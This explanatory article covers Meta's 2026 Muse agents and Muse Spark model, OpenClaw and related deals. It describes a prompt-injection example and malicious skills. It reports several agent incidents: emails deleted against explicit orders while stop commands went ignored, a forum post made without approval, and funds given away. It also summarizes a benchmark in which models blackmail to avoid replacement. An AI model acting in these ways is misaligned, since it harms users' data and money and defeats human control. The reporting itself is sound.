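# Meta's plan for personal and business AI agents: the April 2026 announcement and its results

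## Meta's AI lab and what an AI agent is

On 29 April 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), was building two AI agents, one for individuals and one for businesses. Meta made the business agent available worldwide by mid-2026 and released the personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026).

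Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and almost all its revenue comes from advertising in those apps. Until 2026, its main AI product for the public was Meta AI, a chat assistant that people can open from inside the apps.

### How an agent differs from an assistant

An AI agent takes a goal and acts on it, whereas an assistant uses a language model to answer a question and then does nothing more until the person types again. Zuckerberg told investors in April 2026 that Meta wanted agents that would "work day and night" on people's goals, according to the call transcript (Meta, 2026).

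An AI agent runs a language model in a loop. The model can only write text, so an ordinary program finds requests in the model's output, carries them out with tools such as a browser, mailbox, calendar or payment card, and returns the results to the model as more text.

Suppose a user asks for a hotel room near her cousin's wedding for two nights, at under $180 a night. The program gives the model this goal and a list of the tools it may use. The model writes a plan to find the date and venue, search for hotels nearby, compare them and book one. It then makes its first tool call, a line in a fixed format that names a tool and what the tool should do. In this case, the call is to search the mailbox for the wedding invitation. The program runs the search and adds the invitation to the text that the model works from. The model runs again on this longer text, picks out the venue and calls the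 browser. The nearest hotel is full and the next one costs $210, so the model changes its plan and searches farther out. This cycle repeats, perhaps twenty times, until the model has found a room. A well-designed agent then stops and asks the user before it pays.

According to PYMNTS's *Meta Targets Mass Market Automation With New Muse AI Agent*, the Muse agent can open a browser, fill out forms, keep working after the user closes the app, and check back when it needs approval for an email or a purchase.

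The more steps a task takes, the more likely an agent is to get it wrong. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and nothing catches the errors, a twenty-step task succeeds about two times in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). Real agents do better when they can notice a failed step and try again, but worse when an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong weekend, looks fine at every later step. This may be partly why agents first became popular in programming, where it is easy to run the code and see whether it works. Zuckerberg gave a different explanation on the July 2026 results call, saying that engineers are more technical than most people and will put in the time to make an agent work (transcript, Meta, 2026). Agents were still not widely used outside that group when the Muse agent came out in September, according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*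 (2026).

### Prompt injection, inference and the cost of computing

The loop has a built-in security problem. Everything the agent reads enters the same stream of text as the user's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. In an attack called prompt injection, someone puts instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. For example, a hotel's page might include an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the guest's recent emails to a certain address. An agent with access to the mailbox could send the emails, while a chat assistant with no tools could at worst write a foolish response.

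Each turn of the loop runs the model again on a longer text, so a single hotel booking can take many times the computing of a chat reply. Running a trained model to answer or act, as opposed to training it, is called inference. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors in April that the most important purpose of the company's investments was to supply enough inference capacity for agents that would serve billions of people.

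Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets, here mainly data centers and computer chips. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations that is left after capital expenditure. Meta counts two items as capital expenditure: purchases of property and equipment, and principal payments on finance leases, which are leases that work much like buying in instalments. The second-quarter results from Meta (2026) give the sum for April to June 2026:

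$31.86 billion (cash from operations) − $30.12 billion (purchases) − $0.96 billion (lease payments) = $0.78 billion

The same calculation gave $8.55 billion a year earlier. Meta's profit for the 2026 quarter was $15.8 billion. Profit differs from free cash flow because accountants spread the cost of a data center over the years it is used, while the cash leaves when the company pays the builder. Free cash flow therefore reflects construction spending immediately, which makes it more informative than profit when a company is building heavily.

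### How Meta Superintelligence Labs began

MSL grew out of the failure of Llama 4, a language model that Meta released in April 2025. Critics widely dismissed it as a dud, as Kahn recalled in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026). Meta's Llama models were "open weight", meaning that anyone could download them free, run them and modify them. Meta had published strong scores for Llama 4 on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, but later admitted that it got some of them with unreleased versions tuned for particular tasks. The public version did not perform as well. This is a good reason to want outside tests of what Meta has since published about its own models.

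Zuckerberg responded by bringing in new leadership. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale AI, a start-up that labels data for training AI models, valuing the firm at about $29 billion. Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, then 28, joined Meta as its first chief AI officer, and a good part of the money seems to have been for him.

On 30 June Zuckerberg announced the new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), in a memo to employees. "Superintelligence" means AI that surpasses human intelligence. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs* quotes him calling Wang the "most impressive founder of his generation". The memo said that Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub, would run MSL with Wang, and it listed another 11 new hires. Friedman would work mainly on products and applied research, according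 to eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*. MSL also took in nearly everyone at Meta who already built large AI models. Fortune (2025) listed the Llama teams, the product teams and the older research group FAIR, alongside a new unit for the next generation of models.

Meta's hiring campaign drew as much attention as the memo. Kahn wrote that the pay packages reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said that Meta's $100 million offers had failed to win over his employees. At the end of June, Fortune (2025) observed that he was at least partly wrong, since Bloomberg had just reported that four OpenAI researchers were leaving for Wang's team.

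Meta kept reorganizing its AI operation. In August 2025 Wang led another reshuffle of the operation, which by then had thousands of staff. In March 2026 Meta set up a separate applied engineering group under Maher Saba, who reported to the chief technology officer instead of to Wang. Many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging in case MSL's longer-term research was slow to yield products. Zuckerberg sounded sure of the lab throughout. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) he said it already had the highest "talent density" in the industry. The lab had not yet released a language model, so investors had no way to check this. Its first, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, three weeks before he announced the agents.

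### The letter of July 2025

Zuckerberg explained the lab's purpose in a short public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025. It opens with the claim that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". In his view, the open question was what people should direct it towards.

Zuckerberg gives two answers in the letter. He attributes the first to unnamed others in the industry. He says they want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output". Meta's answer is to give each person their own superintelligence that knows them well, understands their goals and helps achieve them. He expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting with each other. He also expected glasses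 to become the main computing device, because they can see and hear what the wearer sees and hears.

He argues for the second answer from history. Two hundred years ago, 90% of people farmed to survive. Technology freed most of them for other pursuits, and progress came from individuals who followed their own aspirations. But this example does not support the contrast very well, because machines freed people from farming by automating farm work. Possible futures can still differ in who directs the machines and who gains from them, but that difference is much narrower than a choice between helping people and replacing them.

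The distinction is also unclear in Meta's own products. A business agent that answers customers at night does work that a shop would otherwise pay someone to do, or leave undone. Zuckerberg renewed the argument in a longer letter in August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, writing that invention, "not automation", would be superintelligence's greatest contribution. The trade publication PPC Land countered with the example of Advantage+, a set of Meta advertising tools that automatically chooses a campaign's audience, placement and budget. The tools do what human media buyers used to do, and the campaigns run through them were bringing in more than $75 billion a year.

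In the 2025 letter, Zuckerberg also warned that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released as open source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a possible retreat from the Llama policy. That reading proved correct when Meta released Muse Spark without offering it for download.

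The letter doesn't mention AI agents or give any dates, and the only product it names is glasses. But in April 2026, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta had been working on personal and business agents since he first wrote about personal superintelligence.

### Why an advertising company wants agents

Fortune (2025) reported in August that analysts thought shareholders still wanted what Meta had always promised them: better products that hold people's attention and so sell more ads, with superintelligence as a means to that end.

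Meta's apps are free to use, and businesses pay to advertise on them. Meta uses ranking systems to choose which posts and ads each person sees. In the first quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $55.0 billion of Meta's $56.3 billion in revenue, or about 98%. Ad revenue grew 33% from a year earlier, as Meta showed 19% more ads and charged 12% more per ad (1.19 × 1.12 = 1.33).

Little of this growth can come from new users, because Meta is running out of people to add. An estimated 3.56 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in March 2026. By the third quarter the figure was 3.64 billion, only 3% more than a year earlier. Meta therefore has to earn more from its existing users, and agents offer several ways to do so.

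An agent could help Meta learn what people want. Zuckerberg said in April that Meta's ranking systems had so far relied on statistical patterns in what types of people engage with what types of content, and that the new language models would let the company understand what each person cares about. An agent could add to that understanding, because someone who asks it for help finding a flat or training for a marathon states a goal that a ranking system would have to guess from clicks.

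Meta's strongest reason to build agents is that businesses already advertise and chat with customers on its apps. In October 2025 Zuckerberg said that Meta's messaging apps had more than a billion active threads with business accounts every day, on everything from product questions to customer support. Revenue from ads that open a WhatsApp chat with the seller was up 60% in a year. Such an ad is worth more to a small shop if somebody answers the chat, and an agent can do that at any hour.

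Meta could also charge for the agents themselves. Li suggested commissions on purchases or a premium version of the personal agent. In July Zuckerberg described a mix of subscriptions and volume-based prices for business agents. He also said he expected more of these products to work like Meta's ads, where a business pays only when it gets results. Meta's apps made only $885 million from sources other than advertising in the first quarter of 2026, under 2% of total revenue. Most of that came from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions.

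The ad business also made Meta's investment in computing less risky than it would be for a company with no other use for the machines. Meta's capital expenditure was $28 billion in 2023, and by October 2025 the company expected to spend $70–72 billion that year. Zuckerberg argued then that building early was right even if superintelligence came late, because the ranking and ad systems could profitably use far more computing than they had. In the worst case, he said, Meta would slow its construction and grow into what it had built. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the ad systems continuing to profit from extra computing at a much larger scale, which nobody could know in advance.

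Agents might also hurt Meta's advertising business, which pays for them, because a person who sends an agent to find a hotel doesn't see the ads they would scroll past while looking on Instagram. If people are going to use agents anyway, Meta would presumably prefer that they use its own, since it could then at least take a share of the sale. The Muse agent had no ads when it came out, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), and Wang said that Meta was exploring revenue from commerce instead.

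## OpenClaw and Meta's first experience with agents, to March 2026

When Zuckerberg presented Meta's agents in April 2026, he compared them with OpenClaw, a free personal agent that people install on their own computers. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025. He had earlier founded and left a company that makes document software, then taken a break from programming before returning to experiment with AI.

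Steinberger first called the program Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, after Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic complained about its trademark, so he switched to Moltbot on 27 January, and then to OpenClaw three days later because he didn't like the sound of Moltbot.

The program spread very fast under all these names. TechCentral.ie's *OpenClaw creator announces move to OpenAI* (2026) put January's downloads at an estimated 2.3 million. By 2 March the project had 247,000 stars on GitHub, which are roughly like bookmarks. Neither figure counts users, since one person can download a program several times and many people star projects they never install. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* partly blamed the craze for a shortage of Mac minis, the small Apple desktop computers that enthusiasts used to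 run their agents.

Steinberger had caught the attention of both Altman and Zuckerberg, according to Roytburg's *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (2026). On 15 February, Altman announced that Steinberger would join OpenAI to "drive the next generation of personal agents", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenClaw founder Steinberger joins OpenAI, open-source bot becomes foundation* (2026). OpenClaw passed to a foundation and stayed open source, with continued support from OpenAI, according to Mijares Torres's *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (2026). The maker of the best-known personal agent had gone to a competitor ten weeks before Zuckerberg announced one. Meta reportedly later modelled a prototype on OpenClaw.

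### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw is the ordinary program in the agent loop and has no language model of its own. To install it, the user types commands into a terminal, a window that accepts only text. The user then chooses a model, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and enters a key that lets OpenClaw send requests to the company that runs the model. OpenClaw is free, but that company usually charges for each request, so using it can be expensive.

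The user then connects a messaging app such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal or Discord, where the agent appears as a contact. Someone on a train can text the agent to ask for last year's insurance policy, and it searches their home computer or email and texts back the result.

A language model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so OpenClaw stores what the agent should remember in plain text files on the user's computer. One of them, MEMORY.md, holds lasting facts and rules. OpenClaw adds the files to the model's prompt, and the agent can edit them. Because they are plain text, users who don't mind opening them can easily inspect and correct the agent's memory.

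Users can extend the agent with skills. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions for the model on how to do a particular job and which tools to call. Some skills come with OpenClaw, and others come from strangers on the internet. If two skills have the same name, the agent uses the one in the user's workspace.

OpenClaw can also start work without a message from the user. By default, a timer runs the agent every half hour to check a list of standing tasks, and users can schedule jobs for particular times. This is probably the feature closest to Zuckerberg's promise of agents that work day and night.

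Fans told Reuters that OpenClaw could keep up with their email, deal with insurers and check them in for flights. Some small businesses and freelancers used it to research possible customers. Krebs on Security (2026) quoted a description of engineers whose agents caught errors and proposed changes to their code while the engineers were away from their desks. These accounts come from enthusiasts, so they are better evidence of what the agent could do than of how often it succeeded.

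### What security researchers found

OpenClaw can access a person's email, calendar, messages and files, which makes it both useful and dangerous. Anyone who takes control of the agent, or slips instructions into something it reads, gets the same access. One of the project's maintainers warned that it was "far too dangerous" for people who could not use a command line.

Skills were a weak point because installing one gives the agent a stranger's instructions. Cisco's AI security team tested a skill from an outside developer and found that it sent out data and performed prompt injection without the user noticing. In early 2026, the security firm Koi Security checked 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's public catalog and found that 341, about one in eight, were malicious.

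An agent could also do damage without being hacked. A researcher at OpenAI gave an OpenClaw agent its own X account and a cryptocurrency wallet. He said the agent gave all its tokens to a stranger who begged for money, which cost him $450,000, Landymore reports in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. Jack Luo, a computer science student, told his agent to explore websites made for agents. He later found that it had set up a dating profile for him and was screening matches.

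Landymore reports that executives at Meta and other companies forbade employees to use OpenClaw on work machines. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted its use at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks.

The foundation released OpenClaw 2.0 in August 2026. It was easier for ordinary people to install and had a redesigned interface, but it was not much safer for them, because it still stored passwords unencrypted and left the sandbox, a closed-off area for running untrusted code, off by default.

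### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is the director of alignment at MSL. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini. For several weeks she had let it sort unimportant email in what she called her "toy inbox", and it worked well, so she came to trust it.

She then asked it, over WhatsApp, to look through her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". Landymore reproduces screenshots of what followed. The agent wrote that it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of messages to keep. Yue told it not to, and then to stop, but it wrote that it would keep looping until it had cleared everything old. She tried again in capitals, with no effect. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes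 there.

Afterwards the agent wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan first. Some accounts said she lost her whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists only an attempt to delete emails. "Hundreds" seems the best estimate, although it rests on the agent's own description. The loss may also have been temporary, because archived messages stay in the mailbox and most email services keep trashed ones for some weeks.

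Yue blamed a process called compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to hold the conversation, the instructions and every email the agent reads. When the window fills up, the program compresses the older text, which loses detail. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and in the process the agent "lost my original instruction", she wrote in a post quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Tom's Hardware pointed out that a rule in the file MEMORY.md would have survived, because compaction doesn't affect that file.

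This plausibly explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it ignored her later orders to stop, which were new messages. They may have been waiting in a queue while the agent finished what it was doing. Other users told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a message that says only "stop", but each of hers contained other words. Yue also wondered whether a leftover instruction to "be proactive" was a cause, though before the incident she had deleted every one she could find in the agent's files.

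The agent's apology is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model will readily write a confession whether or not it accurately describes an earlier run. When Yue asked about her instruction, the agent wrote that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, which doesn't fit easily with her view that the instruction had been lost.

Whatever the exact cause, the inbox's only protection was an instruction in a chat. If the ordinary program around the model had refused to delete anything until Yue pressed a button, the emails would have been safe even if the model lost that instruction. Testing on the toy inbox could not have revealed the problem because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Yue fairly called the episode a "rookie mistake", but most users of a mass-market agent would be beginners.

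Her post drew nearly 10 million views, and speakers discussed it on the main stage at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, used "accountability laundering" there to describe companies blaming an algorithm when something goes wrong. She wanted a full audit trail of what an agent did and who was responsible. Responsibility is unclear in Yue's case because OpenClaw is a free program that she had set up herself. A company that designs an agent, runs it on its own computers and offers it to billions of people has a much weaker case for blaming the user.

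### The unapproved post at Meta

Yue's agent was not a Meta product, but Meta had a similar incident with its own software a few weeks later. The Information first reported it in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, using internal messages and an incident report.

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw to analyze the question. The agent posted its advice as a reply on the forum without the engineer's approval. The employee who had asked the question followed the advice. This led to some engineers having access for about two hours to systems they had no permission to see, including sensitive company and user data.

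Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". A source told The Information that there was no evidence that anyone had used the access or made the data public. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* suggested that this may have been mostly luck. Meta's statement is consistent with the report only if "mishandled" means misused, since the data was open to people who should not have had access to it.

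The word "rogue" in the headline overstates what the agent did. It posted a reply that nobody had approved, and a person then made the change that exposed the data. Meta's internal report also mentioned other contributing problems, which press accounts do not specify. A human colleague could have given the same bad advice, but by posting without approval, the agent presumably took away the engineer's chance to check its answer first.

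The incident also shows a limit of asking for approval only before obviously risky actions. Posting on a company forum looks harmless compared with deleting email or spending money. The harm came from what a reader did with the post, and requiring approval for a list of dangerous tools would not have prevented it.

### The companies Meta bought

By March 2026 Meta had also bought Moltbook, a forum where AI agents posted and humans watched. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht had launched it in late January, and it became famous alongside OpenClaw, whose users sent their agents there. At first the site had no way to check that a poster was an agent, and an exposed database let outsiders take control of any agent on it. In March Meta also brought in the team behind Dreamer, a start-up whose software let people build their own agents by describing what they wanted.

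Manus mattered more to the plan that Zuckerberg announced in April, because it already had a working agent and paying customers. The company had its headquarters in Singapore, and its parent, Butterfly Effect, has Chinese roots. In 2025 Manus launched a general-purpose agent that could do market research, write code and analyze data. Meta announced the purchase in late December without disclosing the price, but Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report of more than $2 billion. That would be roughly twenty times Manus' revenue, which was then running at about $100 million a year. Meta said that Manus would supply agents "across our consumer and business products, including in Meta AI", which covers both the personal and the business agents in the April plan.

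In February 2026 Manus released personal agents that, like OpenClaw, worked inside messaging apps. It launched them on Telegram, a competitor of Meta's WhatsApp (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

Chinese authorities opened an investigation into Meta's purchase of Manus soon after it was announced, though Meta said the deal fully complied with the law. From March, China barred the co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April, China's main economic planning agency prohibited the investment and told the parties to withdraw from it, in a statement that Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, described as one line long. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, said this was likely the first publicly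 reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under security rules that took effect in 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) treats Manus as a Chinese company despite its Singapore base, as the Chinese authorities evidently did.

Meta had no update on Manus on its April results call, two days after the order. The separation took most of the summer. According to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026), Meta cut Manus off from its data systems in June and told staff to stop using it, while the founders tried to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. About a week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) put the planned price at $2 billion, close to what Meta had reportedly paid. The buyers included the early investors HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent.

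The split also affected customers' accounts. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), dated 11 August, Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had generated since 29 December 2025, the day Meta acquired the company. They had until 23 August to make a backup, which they could restore two days later. By early September Manus was operating independently under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

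By June, Manus's annual revenue rate had reportedly reached about $500 million, five times its level when Meta bought it. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reported that Butterfly Effect announced on 8 October that it had raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Meta had therefore given up a fast-growing agent business, and it was about to release its own personal agent by the time Manus was independent again.

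## Muse Spark, the model the agents were to run on

Meta planned to run its agents on Muse Spark, a language model it had trained itself, whereas OpenClaw's users choose a model from another company. MSL released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, first in the Meta AI app and website. Over the following weeks, Meta began adding it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses, according to its newsroom post *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026).

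### What the model could do

Muse Spark takes in text, images and speech, and it writes text. Its context window holds up to 262,000 tokens, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes, and 262,000 of them are roughly 200,000 English words. A large window helps an agent because it takes longer to fill, which delays the compaction that Yue blamed for her lost emails.

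At launch, users could choose between two modes. Instant mode answers immediately, while Thinking mode first works through the problem in writing. Kahn noted that Meta's earlier models could only answer immediately. Meta also announced a slower Contemplating mode, in which several agents reason in parallel, and promised to add it gradually. Meta's safety report on Contemplating mode is dated 3 June.

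Meta concentrated on health, vision and shopping. More than 1,000 physicians helped select training data on health, according to the longer, technical one of Meta's two posts titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). In one of Meta's examples, a pescatarian with high cholesterol asks the model to put green dots on the suitable foods in a picture and red dots on the rest. In another, the model ranks the snacks on an airport shelf by protein. Shopping mode suggests clothes or furniture using posts from the creators and communities that people already follow, and in May Meta added second-hand listings from Facebook Marketplace.

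Meta AI already had many of the parts of an agent. The software developer Simon Willison reported on launch day that it described 16 tools when he asked it to list them (*Meta's new model is Muse Spark*, 2026). It could search the web, run Python code, look through Meta's product catalog, and search Facebook, Instagram and Threads posts that the user had permission to see. One tool linked a Gmail, Outlook or Google Calendar account. But Meta AI could not yet send an email or book a calendar event, even for users who had linked their accounts, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April.

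Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's architecture, training data or number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). The parameter count matters for the agent plan because it largely determines what each run of a model costs. Meta said only that the model was "small and fast by design".

### How sub-agents share a request

Meta's example of several agents at work was a family planning a trip to Florida. Willison's list included a tool that starts a sub-agent, which is a separate run of the model with its own instructions. With that tool, the request would go roughly like this:

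1. The main model reads the request and splits it into three jobs: draft an itinerary, compare Orlando with the Keys, and find activities for children.
2. It writes a tool call for each job, with instructions.
3. The program around the model starts three sub-agents at the same time. Each works in its own context window.
4. Each sub-agent sends its final text, and nothing else, back to the main model.
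5. The main model combines the three texts into one answer.

If the jobs take 30, 40 and 50 seconds, a single agent needs two minutes to do them in turn. Three sub-agents working in parallel need 50 seconds, plus a little time for splitting and combining the work. Meta still has to run all three jobs, so this saves the user time but not computing. The main model's context window also fills more slowly, because the pages the sub-agents read never enter it.

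The sub-agents in the Florida example also depend on each other in a way Meta did not discuss. The itinerary depends on whether the family is going to Orlando or the Keys, but the sub-agent drafting it starts before the one comparing the two destinations has finished. If their results conflict, the main model has to rewrite the plan or start again. This is a minor problem while the result is only text, but if sub-agents could spend money, one might book a hotel in a place that another was about to rule out.

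In Contemplating mode, parallel agents all work on the same problem, proposing solutions, improving them and merging the results. Meta reported that this mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured a score of 39.9% in Thinking mode (*Muse Spark*, 2026). Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two organizations ran the test.

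### How Meta trained it

MSL spent nine months rebuilding the methods and software that Meta uses to train models. Meta said the new methods could reach the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computing. Its researchers trained a series of small models, fitted a curve relating computing to performance, and compared how much computing each method needed to reach a given level, so the figure is partly an extrapolation. Maverick was also a fairly weak model to compare against, given how poorly Llama 4 did, although Meta said the new model was also much more efficient than the leading rival models available for comparison.

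The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Meta tracked pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in one attempt, and pass@16, the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts. If the model gets a problem right 10% of the time, it has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9^16) of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@16 if the model settles on one approach and stops finding others. Meta reported that both measures rose and that the model also improved on problems it had not seen in training.

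The growth was "log-linear", meaning that each doubling of training steps added about the same amount. Such progress is predictable, but each further gain of the same size takes twice as much training as the one before.

Meta also penalized the model for long reasoning. It didn't publish a formula, but the idea is roughly this, where λ sets how heavily length counts:

reward = correctness − λ × length of reasoning

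On problems such as those in AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model first improved by reasoning for longer. The penalty then led it to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta called "thought compression". After that, its reasoning grew longer again and its results improved further.

The outside tests support Meta's claims about efficiency. Muse Spark used 58 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis' set of benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used 157 million and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used 120 million, both at high reasoning settings, though Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used 57 million. Efficiency may have mattered to Meta as much as the scores, because it wanted to run agents for billions of people.

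### Benchmark results in April 2026

Muse Spark scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. That put it fourth, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 (both 57) and Claude Opus 4.6 (53). Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier, without a reasoning mode. Meta gave Artificial Analysis early access, but the firm ran the tests itself, so the result is better evidence than the scores Meta had published for Llama 4. The 52 is not comparable with later scores because the firm has since changed its index. By July it listed the same model at 43, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026).

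The model did best in the areas Meta had focused on. It came second on MMMU-Pro, a test of problems that include images, with 80.5% to Gemini's 82.4%. In Meta's own testing, it led on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health questions, with 42.8% to GPT-5.4's 40.1%. It also narrowly led on DeepSearchQA, which tests web research.

Muse Spark was weaker at programming and long tasks, which agents often have to do. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a model works through a computer's command line, Meta measured 59.0% for Muse Spark, 65.4% for Claude, 68.7% for Gemini and 75.1% for GPT-5.4. On Artificial Analysis' test of real-world work tasks, Muse Spark scored 1,427, behind GPT-5.4 at 1,676 but ahead of Gemini at 1,320.

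MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions, gives an idea of how long Muse Spark would work on a task. Meta let each model work for up to 24 hours. Muse Spark submitted its work after an average of just under four hours and did well enough for a medal in 15.8% of its attempts, a rate similar to GPT-5.4's 18.6%. Claude and Gemini did much better, though Meta suspected that they had partly memorized winning solutions. Three weeks later, Zuckerberg described agents that would "work day and night", which is longer than Muse Spark's average in this test.

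Meta acknowledged at launch that Muse Spark had gaps in "long-horizon agentic systems and coding workflows." The model did better at customer service, scoring 92% on τ²-Bench Telecom, which simulates a phone company's support desk, though several other models also scored highly.

Meta closed much of the gap during the summer. On 2 September the third update, Muse Spark 1.3, tied with leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

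### From open Llama to closed Muse

Anyone could download Llama, but Meta kept Muse Spark on its own computers. Kahn pointed out that Muse Spark was also harder to access than other closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Meta offered only a private preview of its API to selected partners.

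Neither of Meta's launch posts explains the change. In the newsroom post, Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions, and Wang wrote the same day that there were plans to do so. Zuckerberg went further, writing on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). The closest thing to a reason was a warning about open source that Zuckerberg had given the year before, cited in Engadget's *Meta's Muse Spark model brings reasoning capabilities to the Meta AI app* (2026).

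Meta's safety testing suggests a better reason for not letting people download the model. The company could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so it rated the unprotected model "high risk". After adding protections, it lowered the rating to "moderate or lower", and Meta AI refused 98% of dangerous requests on one biology benchmark. Some protections are trained into the model, but others, such as monitoring users over time for signs of malicious intent, work only while the model runs on Meta's computers. People who download a model can run it without the monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing. Meta did not assess that kind of retraining because users had no access to the model's files.

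Meta also had an obvious commercial reason to keep the model closed, since a company can charge for a model that others cannot copy. Meta kept the next version closed too and began selling access to it in July, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*.

Developers objected because many had built products on Llama. *Life After Llama* called the change a significant loss for them, as Meta had been the leading American champion of open models. Willison had valued the Llama 3 models small enough to run on a laptop and hoped Meta would release such models again. The change also leaves users of Meta's personal agent with less choice. They have to trust Meta with both the model and their data, while an OpenClaw user who distrusts one company's model can switch to another or run an open one at home.

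### What the safety tests covered

Meta tested Muse Spark for three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct the AI or shut it down. Summer Yue, whose OpenClaw agent had deleted her emails in February, was the contact for the safety report.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) concluded that Muse Spark lacked the autonomous capability needed to pose loss-of-control risks. The safety report bases this conclusion largely on weak test results. Meta had set a 60% medal rate on MLE-Bench as the threshold for a sign that a model could automate important parts of AI research, and Muse Spark scored far below it. The model also solved 42.9% of a set of programming tasks that take a person more than an hour, below the threshold of about 50%.

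These thresholds are for catastrophes, but an agent can do ordinary damage with much less skill, such as deleting an inbox, which takes no research ability. Poor results on long tasks may even be a bad sign for users, who need an agent to finish a job without mistakes.

The Agentic Misalignment benchmark is more relevant to people who would give an agent access to their email. In it, the model oversees email at a simulated company. The scenario reveals that the company plans to replace the model or has goals that conflict with the model's own, and the model can protect itself or its goal only by doing harm, such as blackmailing someone. Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7% of 234 cases, and Gemini in about 51%. Claude and GPT-5.4 never did. The scenario is contrived and leaves the model no ethical way to keep its goal, so these rates don't predict how often email agents would resort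 to blackmail in ordinary use. But the results for Claude and GPT-5.4 show that developers can make a model that behaves well in this test, which Meta had not yet done.

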